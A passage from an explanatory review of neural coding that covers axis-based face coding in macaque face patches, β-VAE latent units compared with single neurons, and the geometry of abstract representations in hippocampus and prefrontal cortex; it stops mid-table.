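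### Faces as points in a 50-dimensional space

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, described faces with an active appearance model, a tool from computer vision that separates the shape of a face from its surface. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties*, which applies the same method to artificial networks, explains how to build the space from frontal photographs:

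1. Mark the same landmarks on every face, such as the outline and the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth.
2. Find the directions in which the landmark positions vary most across faces. This is principal component analysis, and the first 25 directions are the shape dimensions.
3. Morph every photograph so that its landmarks sit at their average positions, and repeat the analysis on the morphed images. The first 25 directions are the appearance dimensions, which capture things like skin texture.

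A face is then a list **f** of 50 numbers, and any such list can be turned back into a picture. The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces* reports that Chang and Tsao drew 2,000 random faces from this space. The cells' firing rates followed a simple rule, which *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes as

*r* = **c** · **f** + *c*₀

The dot means multiplying each coordinate of the face by a weight and adding up the results. The weights **c** form the cell's preferred axis. The firing rate rises steadily as a face moves along this axis and stays the same as the face moves at right angles to it.

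Suppose a cell's firing rate depends on only two coordinates and equals 10 + 4*f*₁ + 3*f*₂ spikes per second. Faces at (1, 0) and (−0.5, 2) both give 14 spikes per second, although they may look very different. Chang and Tsao confirmed this kind of prediction by making faces that looked drastically different but produced identical responses in single cells. That would be hard to explain if each cell stood for a particular person. Each cell's response also gives one linear equation in the 50 coordinates, so the responses of enough cells with different axes determine the face, and Chang and Tsao could reconstruct faces from the population's activity.

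Some of the publicity went further, claiming that the study had "cracked the code" of individual face recognition. Rossion and Taubert (2017) rejected this claim in *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*. They wrote that the idea of one neuron per face was a straw man, because physiologists had long proposed that populations of cells encode individual faces. Their complaint about novelty is fair, but it isn't evidence against the linear rule.

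### Why a preferred axis may have no name

A neuron with a single preferred axis may still mix several interpretable features, because any linearly mixed neuron has such an axis. In the lever task, a cell with rate β₀ + β₁*a* + β₂*b* has the axis (β₁, β₂), which points partly towards the picture and partly towards the rule. An axis code rules out nonlinear mixing of the chosen features but allows any amount of linear mixing.

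Science News' *Brains encode faces piece by piece* gives the example of a cell tuned to an axis along which nose width and eye size change together. A change in lip shape would not affect the cell's response, and English has no word for that axis. In earlier work with the appearance model, explaining one cell took a combination of about six of the model's dimensions on average. Those dimensions don't have obvious names either, because they are principal components, which are directions of large variation in a particular set of photographs.

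Predictive accuracy can't determine which feature names are right either, because rotating the 50 axes of the face space together with every cell's weights leaves all the predicted rates unchanged. Describing a cell's response might take six coordinates in one system and only one in another, so we need another criterion for choosing the coordinates.

The axes don't seem to be scattered at random. According to *Information-theoretical analysis of the neural code for decoupled face representation*, the original recordings showed separate groups of cells for shape and for texture, which would make the code axis-aligned at a coarse level. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* used photorealistic macaque images in which the experimenters swapped the eyes, mouth, head and body between individuals. Neurons in two anterior patches responded mostly to local features,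 with very little selectivity for combinations. So a cell may well respond mainly to the eyes or to the mouth. But two pairs of eyes differ in size, spacing, slant and colour, and swapping whole parts doesn't show which of these differences a cell responds to.

### Learning the coordinates from the images

A β-variational autoencoder (β-VAE) offers a way to find coordinates without looking at the neurons. It has two halves. The encoder turns an image **x** into values for a small set of latent units **z**, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from those values alone. The encoder gives each unit a mean and a spread rather than an exact value, and the decoder receives a random draw. Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over all images:

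E[log *p*(**x** | **z**)] − β · KL(*q*(**z** | **x**) ‖ *p*(**z**))

The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder assigns a high probability to the original image, given the values it received. This encourages the latent units to keep the information needed to redraw the face.

In the second term, *q*(**z** | **x**) is the encoder's distribution over latent values for this image, and *p*(**z**) is a fixed prior in which each unit's value independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A unit whose value doesn't depend on the image can match the prior exactly, so it adds nothing to the divergence. A unit that encodes its feature to within a tenth of the prior's spread adds about 2.3 on average, the natural logarithm of 10. Encoding the feature therefore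 improves the objective only if it raises the log probability of the image by more than 2.3 when β is 1, or by more than 23 when β is 10.

A high β therefore leaves only a few units active. It also discourages redundancy, because encoding hair length in two units incurs the penalty twice. In practice, the active units often follow one recognisable feature each, which machine-learning researchers call a disentangled representation. The prior alone doesn't determine the axes, because a round Gaussian cloud looks the same after any rotation. Unsupervised training can't guarantee disentangling without further assumptions about the model and the data, so researchers need to measure whether a given network has disentangled its images.

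### Do the latent units match single neurons?

In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) compared such units with neurons in the anterior medial face patch (AM), near the front of the temporal lobe. They used existing recordings of 159 neurons from two macaques that had passively viewed 2,100 photographs of faces. The monkeys saw each photograph three to five times, for 150 milliseconds each time. The networks trained on mirror images of the same photographs.

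The main measure is an alignment score. For each neuron, a lasso regression predicts its responses from the latent units, with a penalty that sets weights to zero if they contribute little. Dividing the size of each remaining weight by their sum gives a share *p*_d for each unit *d*. With *D* units in the model, the neuron's score is

1 + Σ_d *p*_d log_*D* *p*_d

which is 1 minus the entropy of the shares. In a model with ten units, a neuron that depends on one unit scores 1, one that depends equally on two scores 0.70, one that depends equally on six scores 0.22, and one that depends equally on all ten scores 0. The overall score averages the neurons, giving more influence to those with larger total weights. Neurons that the model can't predict at all have no effect on it, so the score describes the form of the match without telling us how many neurons the model explains.

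Higgins and colleagues estimated a ceiling for the score by treating random subsets of 10 to 50 recorded neurons as if they were models of the whole population. These subsets scored below 1 because many neurons resemble one another. The β-VAEs' average score was evidently close to that of the subsets, though the high p-value (p = 0.43) doesn't prove that the two are equal. The ceiling also doesn't show that the neurons are pure, because a population of mixed cells with overlapping preferences would have a ceiling below 1 too, and a model with similarly mixed units might reach it.

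A second, more informative result comes from 400 β-VAEs that Higgins and colleagues trained, using 40 values of β and ten random starting points for each. They measured disentanglement without labels or neurons, by checking whether networks with the same β had learned the same individual units. This measure had a correlation of 0.96 with the alignment score. β could explain part of that correlation, since raising it changes how many units stay active, but the relationship also held among networks with the same β. It is hard to see why networks with more reproducible units would match the neurons better if the neurons responded to arbitrary combinations of facial features.

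The rival models each lacked something that the β-VAE had:

| Model | How it differs from the β-VAE |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Learns only to reconstruct, with no prior |
| Standard variational autoencoder | β stays at 1 |
| Small classifier | Same encoder, but learns to tell the 2,100 faces apart |
| VGG-Face | Much larger network that learned to recognise 2,622 people from other photographs |
| Principal component analysis | Finds linear directions of greatest variation in the pixels |
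| Independent component analysis | Finds linear components that are statistically independent |
| Active appearance model | Uses landmarks placed by hand |

All of them had significantly lower alignment scores. Many idle units could by themselves raise a model's score, because they leave it fewer units to spread its weights over. Higgins and colleagues therefore added a random model with the same sparseness as the β-VAEs, and it also scored lower. The β-VAE again scored highest on another measure, the neuron's highest correlation with any one unit divided by the sum of its correlations with all units. Different neurons also matched different units, so the result didn't come from many neurons matching a single feature such as hair.

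Higgins and colleagues then used the match to reconstruct 62 faces that the networks had not seen in training. They paired each latent unit with the one neuron that fitted it best, predicted the unit's value from that neuron's firing, and fed these predictions to the decoder. The best-disentangled β-VAE needed 12 neurons, the standard variational autoencoder 27, and the plain autoencoder 30. When 300 people ranked the reconstructions, the rankings for the β-VAE and the standard version did not differ significantly, but both differed significantly from those for the plain autoencoder.

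The number of neurons is as low as twelve partly because the procedure matches one neuron to each latent unit, so a model with fewer active units needs fewer neurons. The decoder was also trained on faces, so it can produce a fairly plausible face even from poor estimates of the latent values. Comparing the predicted latent values with the true ones is a better test. On this test, the β-VAE did better than every other model tested, though its lead over the plain autoencoder was modest (p = 0.02).

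### How much of the code do these units explain?

In the 2020 preprint *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues contrasted their finding with the "population doctrine" and suggested that the neural code might be interpretable one cell at a time. The published version adds a test of whether people can name the latent units, with only partly encouraging results.

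For each of 11 units, 300 people saw faces change as the unit's value changed, and chose a description from 17 options, including "none of the above". On average, 32.1 per cent chose the most popular label, compared with 11.8 per cent expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9 to 70.5 per cent and exceeded 30 per cent for six units. Some of the disagreement was between similar labels, such as hair length and hair density, so the units are probably more interpretable than the average suggests. Other disagreements, such as between age and hair density, look more like signs that a unit mixes different features. People judged the model's units, and a neuron that matches a unit imperfectly could be harder to name than the unit.

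A bigger problem is that single latent units explain only a few of the neurons well. Higgins and colleagues found that in around 10 per cent of neurons, or about 16 of the 159, one latent unit could explain more than half of the response variance that all 50 units of the appearance model explained together. So it would be wrong to conclude that each AM neuron codes one of these features. A small group of cells comes reasonably close, and the others may follow features that the network didn't find, or mixtures of several.

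The first possibility is serious because the β-VAE had only 2,100 training images, while such networks typically get close to a million. On a more suitable set of faces, it found at least twice as many disentangled dimensions. A better model might match many more cells, or it might find new features and still leave most cells mixed.

The photographs also limit the result. They were greyscale and frontal, with normal lighting and no beards, headgear or strong expressions. A cell that follows face width in these pictures might also respond to head angle or anger, but the experiment couldn't detect this. Each neuron also had to respond roughly twice as strongly to faces as to other objects, which excluded cells that would have been harder to describe in terms of facial features. That is reasonable in a study of face coding, but the result may not hold in the rest of the visual cortex.

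### Averages of neurons are not rotations

Given the rotation argument, one way to test axis alignment is to mix the recorded neurons into artificial ones, without losing information, and see whether the match with single latent units gets worse. Higgins and colleagues ran a test of this kind, and alignment fell sharply for both the β-VAEs and the subsets of neurons. They concluded that the latent units match single neurons better than they match linear combinations of neurons.

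To make each artificial neuron, the researchers drew a random weight for every recorded neuron from a bell curve, removed the minus signs, and scaled the weights to add up to 1. Each artificial neuron is therefore a weighted average of all 159 real ones. A rotation would also use negative weights.

Averaging makes the artificial neurons resemble one another. Even if the real neurons were uncorrelated, two artificial neurons made this way would have a correlation of about 0.64 (2/π), because both give every real neuron a positive weight. Rotating the uncorrelated neurons instead would leave them uncorrelated. If the real neurons had an average correlation of only 0.05, the correlation between two artificial neurons would rise to about 0.94. The artificial population would then consist largely of 159 slightly different copies of the real neurons' average response.

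So the fall in alignment has at least two explanations. The real neurons may be aligned with the latent units, in which case any thorough mixing would reduce the alignment. Or the average response of the patch may depend on many facial features at once, in which case the artificial neurons would score badly even if the real ones had no special orientation. Averaging can also reduce noise in the signal the neurons share, and the lasso might then keep small weights that it had set to zero for a single noisy cell. Higgins and colleagues also scored the artificial neurons slightly differently, using three rounds of cross-validation instead of ten and not removing uninformative latent units first.

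A cleaner control would apply many random rotations to the standardised responses of the real neurons and test whether the original orientation scores higher than nearly all the rotated ones. The same test could be run on the latent units. The comparison between models already provides some evidence about the latent units' orientation, because a plain autoencoder's training objective does not favour any orientation of its latent space, and its units matched the neurons less well than the β-VAE's did. But the models also differ in how much information they keep and how many units they use, whereas rotating the β-VAE's own units would change only the orientation.

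### What other models and human scans add

*What computational model provides the best explanation of face representations* (Chang, Egger and colleagues, 2020) compared how well many models predicted AM cells' responses to real faces. The appearance model did better than all the others except CORnet-Z, a feedforward network trained to classify non-face images. It matched CORnet-Z on some sets of faces and beat it on others. Networks trained specifically to recognise people did poorly. A major reason was that their units had learned to ignore factors such as lighting, which affect the neurons' responses.

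That fits poorly with the idea that AM serves only to identify people. It also shows why comparing how well models predict neural responses can't settle whether single neurons are interpretable. In the same 159 neurons, the β-VAE could match the appearance model when both used few dimensions, but the full set of appearance dimensions explained more. The appearance model therefore captures more of the information in the population, while the β-VAE's units look more like single cells. These results are compatible because rotating a model's dimensions doesn't change how well they linearly predict responses. The success of CORnet-Z doesn't support single-feature coding, because units in object-recognition networks typically mix many features.

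Human brain scans have the same limitation. Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, trained a related disentangling network on photographs of celebrities and used its 24 latent dimensions to predict functional MRI responses. The responses came from four people, who had each viewed about 8,000 faces once and 20 test faces between 40 and 60 times. Soulos and Isik labelled the dimensions themselves, naming 16 and classing the other eight as entangled.

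The disentangled model predicted activity in two face-selective regions about as well as a standard variational autoencoder. This was expected because the two latent spaces had nearly the same geometry, with a canonical correlation of 0.92. The disentangled model's advantage was that its predictors could be named. The dimensions for lighting (mixed with face width) and image tone predicted activity in the occipital face area, towards the back of the brain. The dimensions for background, smile and skin tone, and one entangled dimension, predicted activity in the fusiform face area, which is further forward.

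The entangled dimensions contained some information about identity, but adding them to the named dimensions relevant to identity barely improved the decoding of identity. The readable dimensions therefore contained nearly all the identity information that the model could extract in this data set.

### The axes change during the response

In all the monkey results so far, a cell's response to a face is one number. Higgins and colleagues counted spikes from 50 to 350 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that a cell's preferred axis can change within that window.

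Shi and colleagues recorded from AM and from a patch further back, the middle lateral patch (ML), in three macaques. The animals viewed well over a thousand human faces and 1,392 other objects. To describe all these images in one space, the researchers reduced the activity of a late layer of AlexNet, an object-recognition network, to 60 dimensions. They then estimated each cell's preferred axis once from its responses to objects and once from its responses to faces.

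If a cell had one fixed axis, the axis estimated from its responses to faces should match the one estimated from its responses to objects. In face patch ML, the two were practically unrelated. The object axes nearly all pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, while the face axes pointed in many directions. The two estimates were correlated for artificial units from AlexNet, which have a single axis by construction, so the mismatch in ML probably wasn't just a failure to extrapolate from one kind of image to another.

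Analysing the response in 20-millisecond steps explained the mismatch. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds, a cell's face axis matched its object axis. At about 100 milliseconds, the face axis reversed along the main dimensions of the space in less than 20 milliseconds, and the cell became sensitive to new facial details. The object axis stayed the same throughout. About 62 per cent of ML cells and 57 per cent of AM cells showed a clear reversal, which came somewhat later in AM.

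A strong response wasn't enough to cause the switch. Pictures of headless animal bodies sometimes excited the cells more than faces did but didn't trigger the switch, while some degraded faces triggered it despite weak responses. Because the change appeared in ML before AM, Shi and colleagues think it arises from connections within each patch rather than from signals sent back by AM. They also built a recurrent network in which simple inhibition between neighbouring cells produced a reversal.

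They think the cells first detect a face and then distinguish it from other faces, which fits the evidence well. Early responses identified faces better when they used only a few cells, but late responses did better with more cells. Capturing 90 per cent of the variance in the population's activity took 79 dimensions early and 91 late, which suggests that the later code separates finer details, although a larger share of noise would also raise that count. A decoder trained on early activity failed completely to reconstruct the faces from late activity, and vice versa.

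In the early phase, many cells seem to follow roughly the same variable, something like how face-like the image is. This variable is easy to name, but the cells share it rather than each coding its own feature. In the late phase, the cells are more diverse, and some of what they follow is hard to name. Shi and colleagues generated faces along the direction to which one cell had newly become sensitive. From one end to the other, the eyes moved apart, the chin became rounder, the face looked more feminine and the complexion darkened. Some of these features go together in real faces, so the cell might be following one underlying property that changes them all, but it might equally be following a linear mixture of features.

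Familiarity can also change cells' axes late in the response, according to an earlier finding that Shi and colleagues cite. In *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, cells in AM and two neighbouring regions responded less to familiar faces on average at that stage, but still distinguished one familiar face from another. A label given to a cell using photographs of strangers may therefore not hold when the monkey sees a face it knows.

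The switch makes the β-VAE results ambiguous because they use a single spike count from 50 to 350 milliseconds. Most of that window falls after the switch, so the alignment score probably describes mainly the later code, with some early activity mixed in. A cell that followed one feature before the switch and another after it would look linearly mixed in the total count, and the 10 per cent figure would then understate how many cells follow one feature at any given moment. But a cell that mixes features in both phases would produce the same total. Computing the alignment score separately for each phase would distinguish the two cases.

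## Can neurons mix variables while the population keeps them apart?

The face-patch studies looked for variables along the axes of single neurons. A population can also keep variables apart along directions that don't match any single neuron's axis, as the turned square in the lever task does. To find out whether real populations do this, researchers measure how the activity patterns for different conditions are arranged in activity space. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) applied three such measures to recordings from monkeys, and later studies have adapted them.

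### Measuring the arrangement

Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear decoder on conditions left out of its training. Ordinary cross-validation instead holds back some trials of every condition, so it only tests whether the decoder works despite noise. If a variable splits eight conditions four against four, the experimenters train the decoder on three conditions from each side and test it on the other two. CCGP is the average accuracy over all 4 × 4 = 16 ways to choose those two. If the average is significantly higher than it would be for conditions scattered at random in activity space, the variable is in an abstract format. The motor-cortex test used the same idea, and its decoders of reach direction did worse once the target's motion changed.

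The parallelism score is computed without a decoder, from the angles between one variable's coding directions in different conditions. A coding direction is an arrow from the average activity in one condition to the average activity in another, where the variable has its other value. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Eight conditions, four for each value of the variable, give four arrows, and the score is the average cosine over the six pairs of arrows. It isn't obvious which conditions to pair, so Bernardi and colleagues try all 24 ways of pairing them and keep the highest average. Picking the highest raises the score even for meaningless data, so they compare it with scores from shuffled trials.

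Shattering dimensionality, which fell with learning in the colour-and-shape task, is a linear decoder's average accuracy over all the ways of splitting the conditions into two equal groups. Because it is an accuracy, with chance at 0.5, we can't compare it with the dimensionality of nearly 24 in the two-object task. When three binary variables form a perfect cube in activity space, a linear decoder can separate the two groups without error in only 7 of the 35 splits.

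### Turning up the nonlinear neuron

A small change to the lever task shows how the measures interact. Suppose three neurons fire at rates *a* (the picture), *b* (the rule) and *k*·*a*·*b*, where *k* sets the strength of the nonlinear neuron. The four conditions lie at these points:

- 00 (key, rule 0): (0, 0, 0)
- 10 (cup, rule 0): (1, 0, 0)
- 01 (key, rule 1): (0, 1, 0)
- 11 (cup, rule 1): (1, 1, *k*)

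A picture decoder trained only under rule 0 is fitted to the first two points. It puts all its weight on neuron 1 and its threshold at 0.5. Under rule 1, neuron 1 still fires at 0 for the key and 1 for the cup, so the decoder identifies the picture correctly for any *k*.

Training under rule 1 is riskier. If the decoder puts its boundary midway between the two training points, its weights are the difference between them, (1, 0, *k*), and its threshold is the total at their midpoint, 0.5 + *k*²/2. Under rule 0, the key gives a total of 0, which is below the threshold. The cup gives a total of 1, which is above the threshold only if *k* is less than 1. If *k* is larger than 1, the decoder classifies the cup as the key because it relies heavily on neuron 3, which is silent under rule 0.

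The coding directions for the picture are (1, 0, 0) under rule 0 and (1, 0, *k*) under rule 1, so the parallelism score is 1/√(1 + *k*²).

| *k* | Trained under rule 0, tested under rule 1 | Trained under rule 1, tested under rule 0 | Average | Parallelism score | Can a linear decoder do exclusive-or? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | No |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.89 | Yes |
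| 2 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 0.45 | Yes |

So a moderate amount of nonlinear mixing doesn't reduce generalization here. With *k* = 0.5, the weights 1, 1 and −4 give totals of 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is exclusive-or, and the picture decoder still generalizes perfectly in both directions.

As with the flat tetrahedron, noise limits this compromise. At *k* = 0.5, the boundary for exclusive-or has to pass through a gap only 0.24 wide, compared with 1 for the picture. Bernardi and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a cube in a 100-dimensional space and pushed its corners in random directions. CCGP and shattering dimensionality could both be close to 1 when there was little noise, but with more noise, any gain in one lowered the other.

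Scores from different designs aren't directly comparable, because CCGP depends on which training sets are counted. The table uses only the two natural training sets, in which the rule stays fixed. Bernardi and colleagues also count the diagonals of the square, such as training on the cup under rule 0 and the key under rule 1. The picture and the rule both differ within that pair, so it's ambiguous which one the decoder should follow. On a flat square, the decoder is then at chance for the other two conditions, so a perfect square scores only 0.75 by their method. A perfect cube scores 1, because three training conditions per side are enough to remove the ambiguity.

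Parallel coding directions don't guarantee high CCGP either. If the key and the cup evoke very different activity under one rule but only slightly different activity under the other, a boundary midway between them under the first rule can leave both on the same side under the second.

### A context that monkeys had to infer

Bernardi and colleagues recorded from two macaques while they did a task with a hidden variable. On each trial, the monkey held down a button and saw one of four familiar fractal pictures. It had to release the button for two of the pictures and keep holding it for the other two. For two of the pictures, a correct response brought a liquid reward. For the other two, the monkey only avoided a time-out and a repeat of the trial by responding correctly.

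After 50 to 70 trials the context changed without warning. The correct action flipped for all four pictures, and the reward changed for two of them. Context, reward value and action are thus three binary variables, and their combinations make eight conditions. (A coloured frame gave the context away on a tenth of trials, which the analysis left out.)

The monkeys usually responded wrongly to the first picture after a switch. They then did better than chance on pictures they had not yet seen in the new context, so they must have worked out from one surprise that the correct responses to the other pictures had changed too, rather than relearning each picture separately.

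The recordings covered 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas: the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer surface of the frontal lobe, and the anterior cingulate cortex, on its inner wall. Bernardi and colleagues analyzed two 0.9-second periods. The first ended just after a picture appeared, before these areas could respond to it, so value and action in this period are those of the previous trial. The second began 0.1 seconds after the picture appeared.

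| Area | Neurons | Abstract before the picture | Abstract after the picture | Shattering dimensionality, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral prefrontal | 414 | Context, value, action | Value, action | 0.75 → 0.89 |
| Anterior cingulate | 335 | Context, value, action | Value, action, context very weakly | 0.74 → 0.88 |
| Hippocampus | 629 | Context, value | Context, value, action | 0.70 → 0.88 |

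All three areas held several variables in an abstract format at once, although their neurons mixed variables. In the first period, a linear decoder could make nearly all of the 35 splits better than chance, but very few had a CCGP above chance. Variables that mattered in the task scored highest. The previous action was an exception in the hippocampus, where a decoder trained on all conditions could read it but one trained on some conditions failed on the rest.

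The difference between the two kinds of test is clearest for context. In the anterior cingulate cortex before the picture, ordinary decoding of context was about 90 per cent correct and CCGP was about 0.8. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after the picture, ordinary decoding was again about 90 per cent correct, but CCGP was at chance. Information about context was present in both cases, but only in the first could a decoder trained on some conditions read it in the others.

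The prefrontal areas may lose the abstract format because the monkey has to choose an action at that moment. The right action depends on the picture and the context together, as in exclusive-or, so the brain has to mix the two nonlinearly. This would be like raising *k* above 1 in the three-neuron example. Bernardi and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, but the picture and the chosen action become decodable so close together in time that the researchers couldn't measure the geometry in between. The hippocampus, where value and action became decodable most slowly, kept the context in an abstract format throughout, so it may maintain the context while the prefrontal areas use it.

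None of the areas had a perfectly factorized geometry. Bernardi and colleagues simulated box-shaped arrangements of the eight conditions, adjusting the sides so that CCGP for context, value and action matched the data. In both periods, the recorded populations had a higher shattering dimensionality than any of the 100 simulated boxes for the same area. We would expect this if the real arrangement is a box with its corners pushed out of place, like the example with *k* = 0.5. The simulations used noise of equal strength in every direction, which real neurons don't have, so the size of the difference is less certain than its sign.

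CCGP tests a decoder on conditions it wasn't trained on, but the monkeys had met all eight conditions many times. Bernardi and colleagues assume that a format that lets a decoder generalize would also help an animal in a new situation, which is reasonable, but this experiment didn't test it. The monkeys' inferences after a switch don't prove it either, because an animal that had memorized every possible sequence of trials could make the same inferences without an abstract representation of context.

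### Does the format matter for getting the answer right?

Before the monkeys made an error, neural activity represented the context in a less abstract format. CCGP for context was significantly lower on error trials than on correct ones, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Ordinary decoding of context did not differ significantly between correct and error trials, so the monkeys may still have had the information but held it in the wrong format.

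The figures don't support that conclusion very well. Ordinary decoding also got worse on error trials, by 0.069 in the hippocampus, 0.063 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.053 in the anterior cingulate cortex. In the two prefrontal areas, these drops are almost as large as the drops in CCGP. The decoding drops weren't significant because their estimates were about three times as uncertain as those for CCGP. A general weakening of the context signal on error trials would explain the prefrontal results about as well as a change of format would. The hippocampal result is a little more suggestive of a change of format, but the uncertainty in the decoding drop is still larger than the difference between the two drops.

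The link between errors and a loss of abstraction needn't conflict with earlier work on the two-object task, which linked errors to a loss of nonlinear mixing. In that task the animal had to combine what it remembered, while here the measurement came before the picture, when the animal only had to keep the context ready. Noise can also lower the scores for abstraction and nonlinear mixing at once.

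### People, social gaze and visual scenes

Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, recorded single neurons in neurosurgical patients who learned a task that required similar inferences. They recorded from the hippocampus, the amygdala (a nearby structure important for emotion), the medial frontal cortex and the ventral temporal cortex. Only the hippocampus represented several task variables in an abstract format at once, and only after the patients had learned to make the inference. A similar geometry emerged whether patients learned from spoken instructions or by trial and error.

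The human and monkey results agree for the hippocampus but not for the frontal lobe. This may be because the monkeys were fully proficient before recording began, while the patients were still learning. The frontal cortex might need more practice to develop an abstract format. The frontal neurons still seem to matter for using context. In his dissertation, Courellis (2025) reports that the state of context-coding neurons in the medial frontal cortex just after an instruction predicted how much switching tasks would impair the patient's performance. So far, the hippocampus, which is not part of the neocortex, is the only one of these areas found to have an abstract format in both species.

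Qi, Dal Monte and colleagues (2025) studied this question without a trained task in *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits*. They let pairs of macaques sit face to face, a metre apart, and look wherever they liked. They recorded from one animal in each pair, two animals in all. The two variables were what the animal was looking at (its partner's face or a toy) and its social state, which they called high when the animal looked at the face unusually often relative to the toy during that 100-second stretch.

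| Area | Units | Angle between the two variables' directions | Variables that generalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basolateral amygdala | 537 | 84.9° | Both |
| Anterior cingulate gyrus | 236 | 87.7° | Both |
| Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | 187 | 68.8° | Social state |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 241 | 78.0° | What the animal looked at |

The angles fit the results of the cross-condition generalization test, but they would be weak evidence without it. Qi and colleagues measured the angle after averaging each variable's direction over the values of the other variable. In the population with one neuron per condition, the averaged directions for picture and rule are exactly 90 degrees apart, yet a picture decoder trained under one rule performs at chance under the other.

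Slow drift in a neuron's firing could make that test misleading for social state. Each stretch of high or low social state lasted 100 seconds, and a decoder trained on looks at the face was tested on looks at the toy from the same stretches. Drift caused by tiredness or a small movement of the electrode could affect both kinds of look, so the decoder could appear to generalize by detecting drift rather than social state. Drift is less of a problem for decoding whether a look was at the face or the toy, because those looks alternated much faster.

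Qi and colleagues also report high shattering dimensionality in all four areas, but they define it differently from Bernardi and colleagues. They averaged how accurately decoders could distinguish two conditions, across all six pairs. Four conditions arranged as the corners of a flat square would get a perfect score, because any two corners are distinct. The result therefore shows that the areas kept the four conditions separate, but leaves open whether a linear decoder could have read exclusive-or.

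*Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* (Lindsey and Issa, 2024) examines what happens in visual cortex to information such as an object's pose and background while the brain identifies the object. The brain could discard this information (invariance) or keep it in directions that don't interfere with identity (factorization). Lindsey and Issa's factorization score is the fraction of the variation caused by one variable that lies outside the directions in which the other variables cause most of their variation.

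Lindsey and Issa used existing macaque recordings from 128 sites in V4, a middle stage of the visual pathway, and 128 sites in the inferotemporal cortex. Each site picked up several neurons. Both factorization and invariance were higher in the inferotemporal cortex than in V4. To see whether factorization helps, they rotated the average responses to the 64 objects while leaving the variation around each average unchanged. The average responses were as far apart as before, but changes due to pose and background now ran more often in the directions that distinguish objects. Decoding of object identity became much worse in both areas.

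Lindsey and Issa then turned to artificial vision networks, where they could vary lighting, background, viewpoint and pose separately. For each variable, they made ten versions of each of 100 scenes, giving 4,000 images. Trained networks factorized all four variables more than an untrained one. Across 12 sets of neural and behavioural data, half from macaques and half from humans, networks with more factorization tended to match the data better. Networks that were more invariant to lighting and background also tended to match macaque inferotemporal neurons better, but those more invariant to pose and viewpoint didn't. This suggests that the visual cortex keeps pose and viewpoint in separate directions instead of discarding them, although a correlation across networks is only indirect evidence about the brain.

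Factorization in this sense is a weaker requirement than an abstract format. The directions for pose can be entirely separate from those for identity and still differ between a cup and a key. A decoder trained to read pose from cups might then fail on keys, even though pose never interferes with recognising either object. So the visual results show that the population keeps variables separate, but not that a decoder for one variable would work in every condition.

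### Why training on several tasks produces abstract formats

Artificial networks can develop abstract formats without being explicitly trained to. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units each on images of handwritten digits from 1 to 8. The network had to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. Eight digits can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways, as in the monkey task. In the second hidden layer, only the two trained splits had a CCGP significantly above chance. But a linear decoder could read every split, and the shattering dimensionality was 0.96.

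The rough reason is that each of the network's outputs is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activity. For the network to report "odd" equally strongly for small and large digits, switching from even to odd must shift the hidden activity by about the same amount along the output's weights in both cases. Training doesn't reward differences between the two shifts in other directions. If it shrinks those differences, the shifts point closer to the same direction, and the parallelism score rises. The shrinking is incomplete, so the other splits stay readable when there is little noise.

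The network has only two outputs, and it forms abstract representations of exactly what it must report, which would be of limited use to an animal. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (2023), Johnston and Fusi trained feedforward networks on many classification tasks that all depended on the same few underlying variables. The networks formed abstract representations of the underlying variables themselves, and could then learn new tasks from few examples. The same happened with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards.

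The argument about output weights extends to this case. Suppose the underlying variables are an object's size and weight, and each task divides the size-weight plane with a different straight line. A single task only requires the network to compute which side of its line the object is on. With many lines at different angles, the answers together determine size and weight fairly closely, and the hidden layer can serve all the tasks by representing each variable along a consistent direction. This depends on the tasks sharing those variables. If every task assigned its labels arbitrarily, no small set of variables would be enough for all of them, and the network would need a high-dimensional code.

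Bernardi and colleagues also trained a network by reinforcement learning on a simulated version of the monkeys' task. Context was neither an input nor an output, but it became abstract in the last hidden layer in a considerable fraction of training runs. It did not in other runs with the same task and method, so the task makes an abstract format likely but does not guarantee it.

### What the scores leave open about single neurons

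By the rotation argument, none of the three measures can show whether the abstract variables lie along single neurons. They can't even show whether any neuron is free of nonlinear mixing.

The example with *k* = 0.5 shows how far this goes. It has two pure neurons and one nonlinear one. We can spread the same three signals evenly over four neurons, with a baseline of 0.5 for two of them to keep the rates from going negative:

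| Condition | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 (key, rule 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 (cup, rule 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 01 (key, rule 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 11 (cup, rule 1) | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

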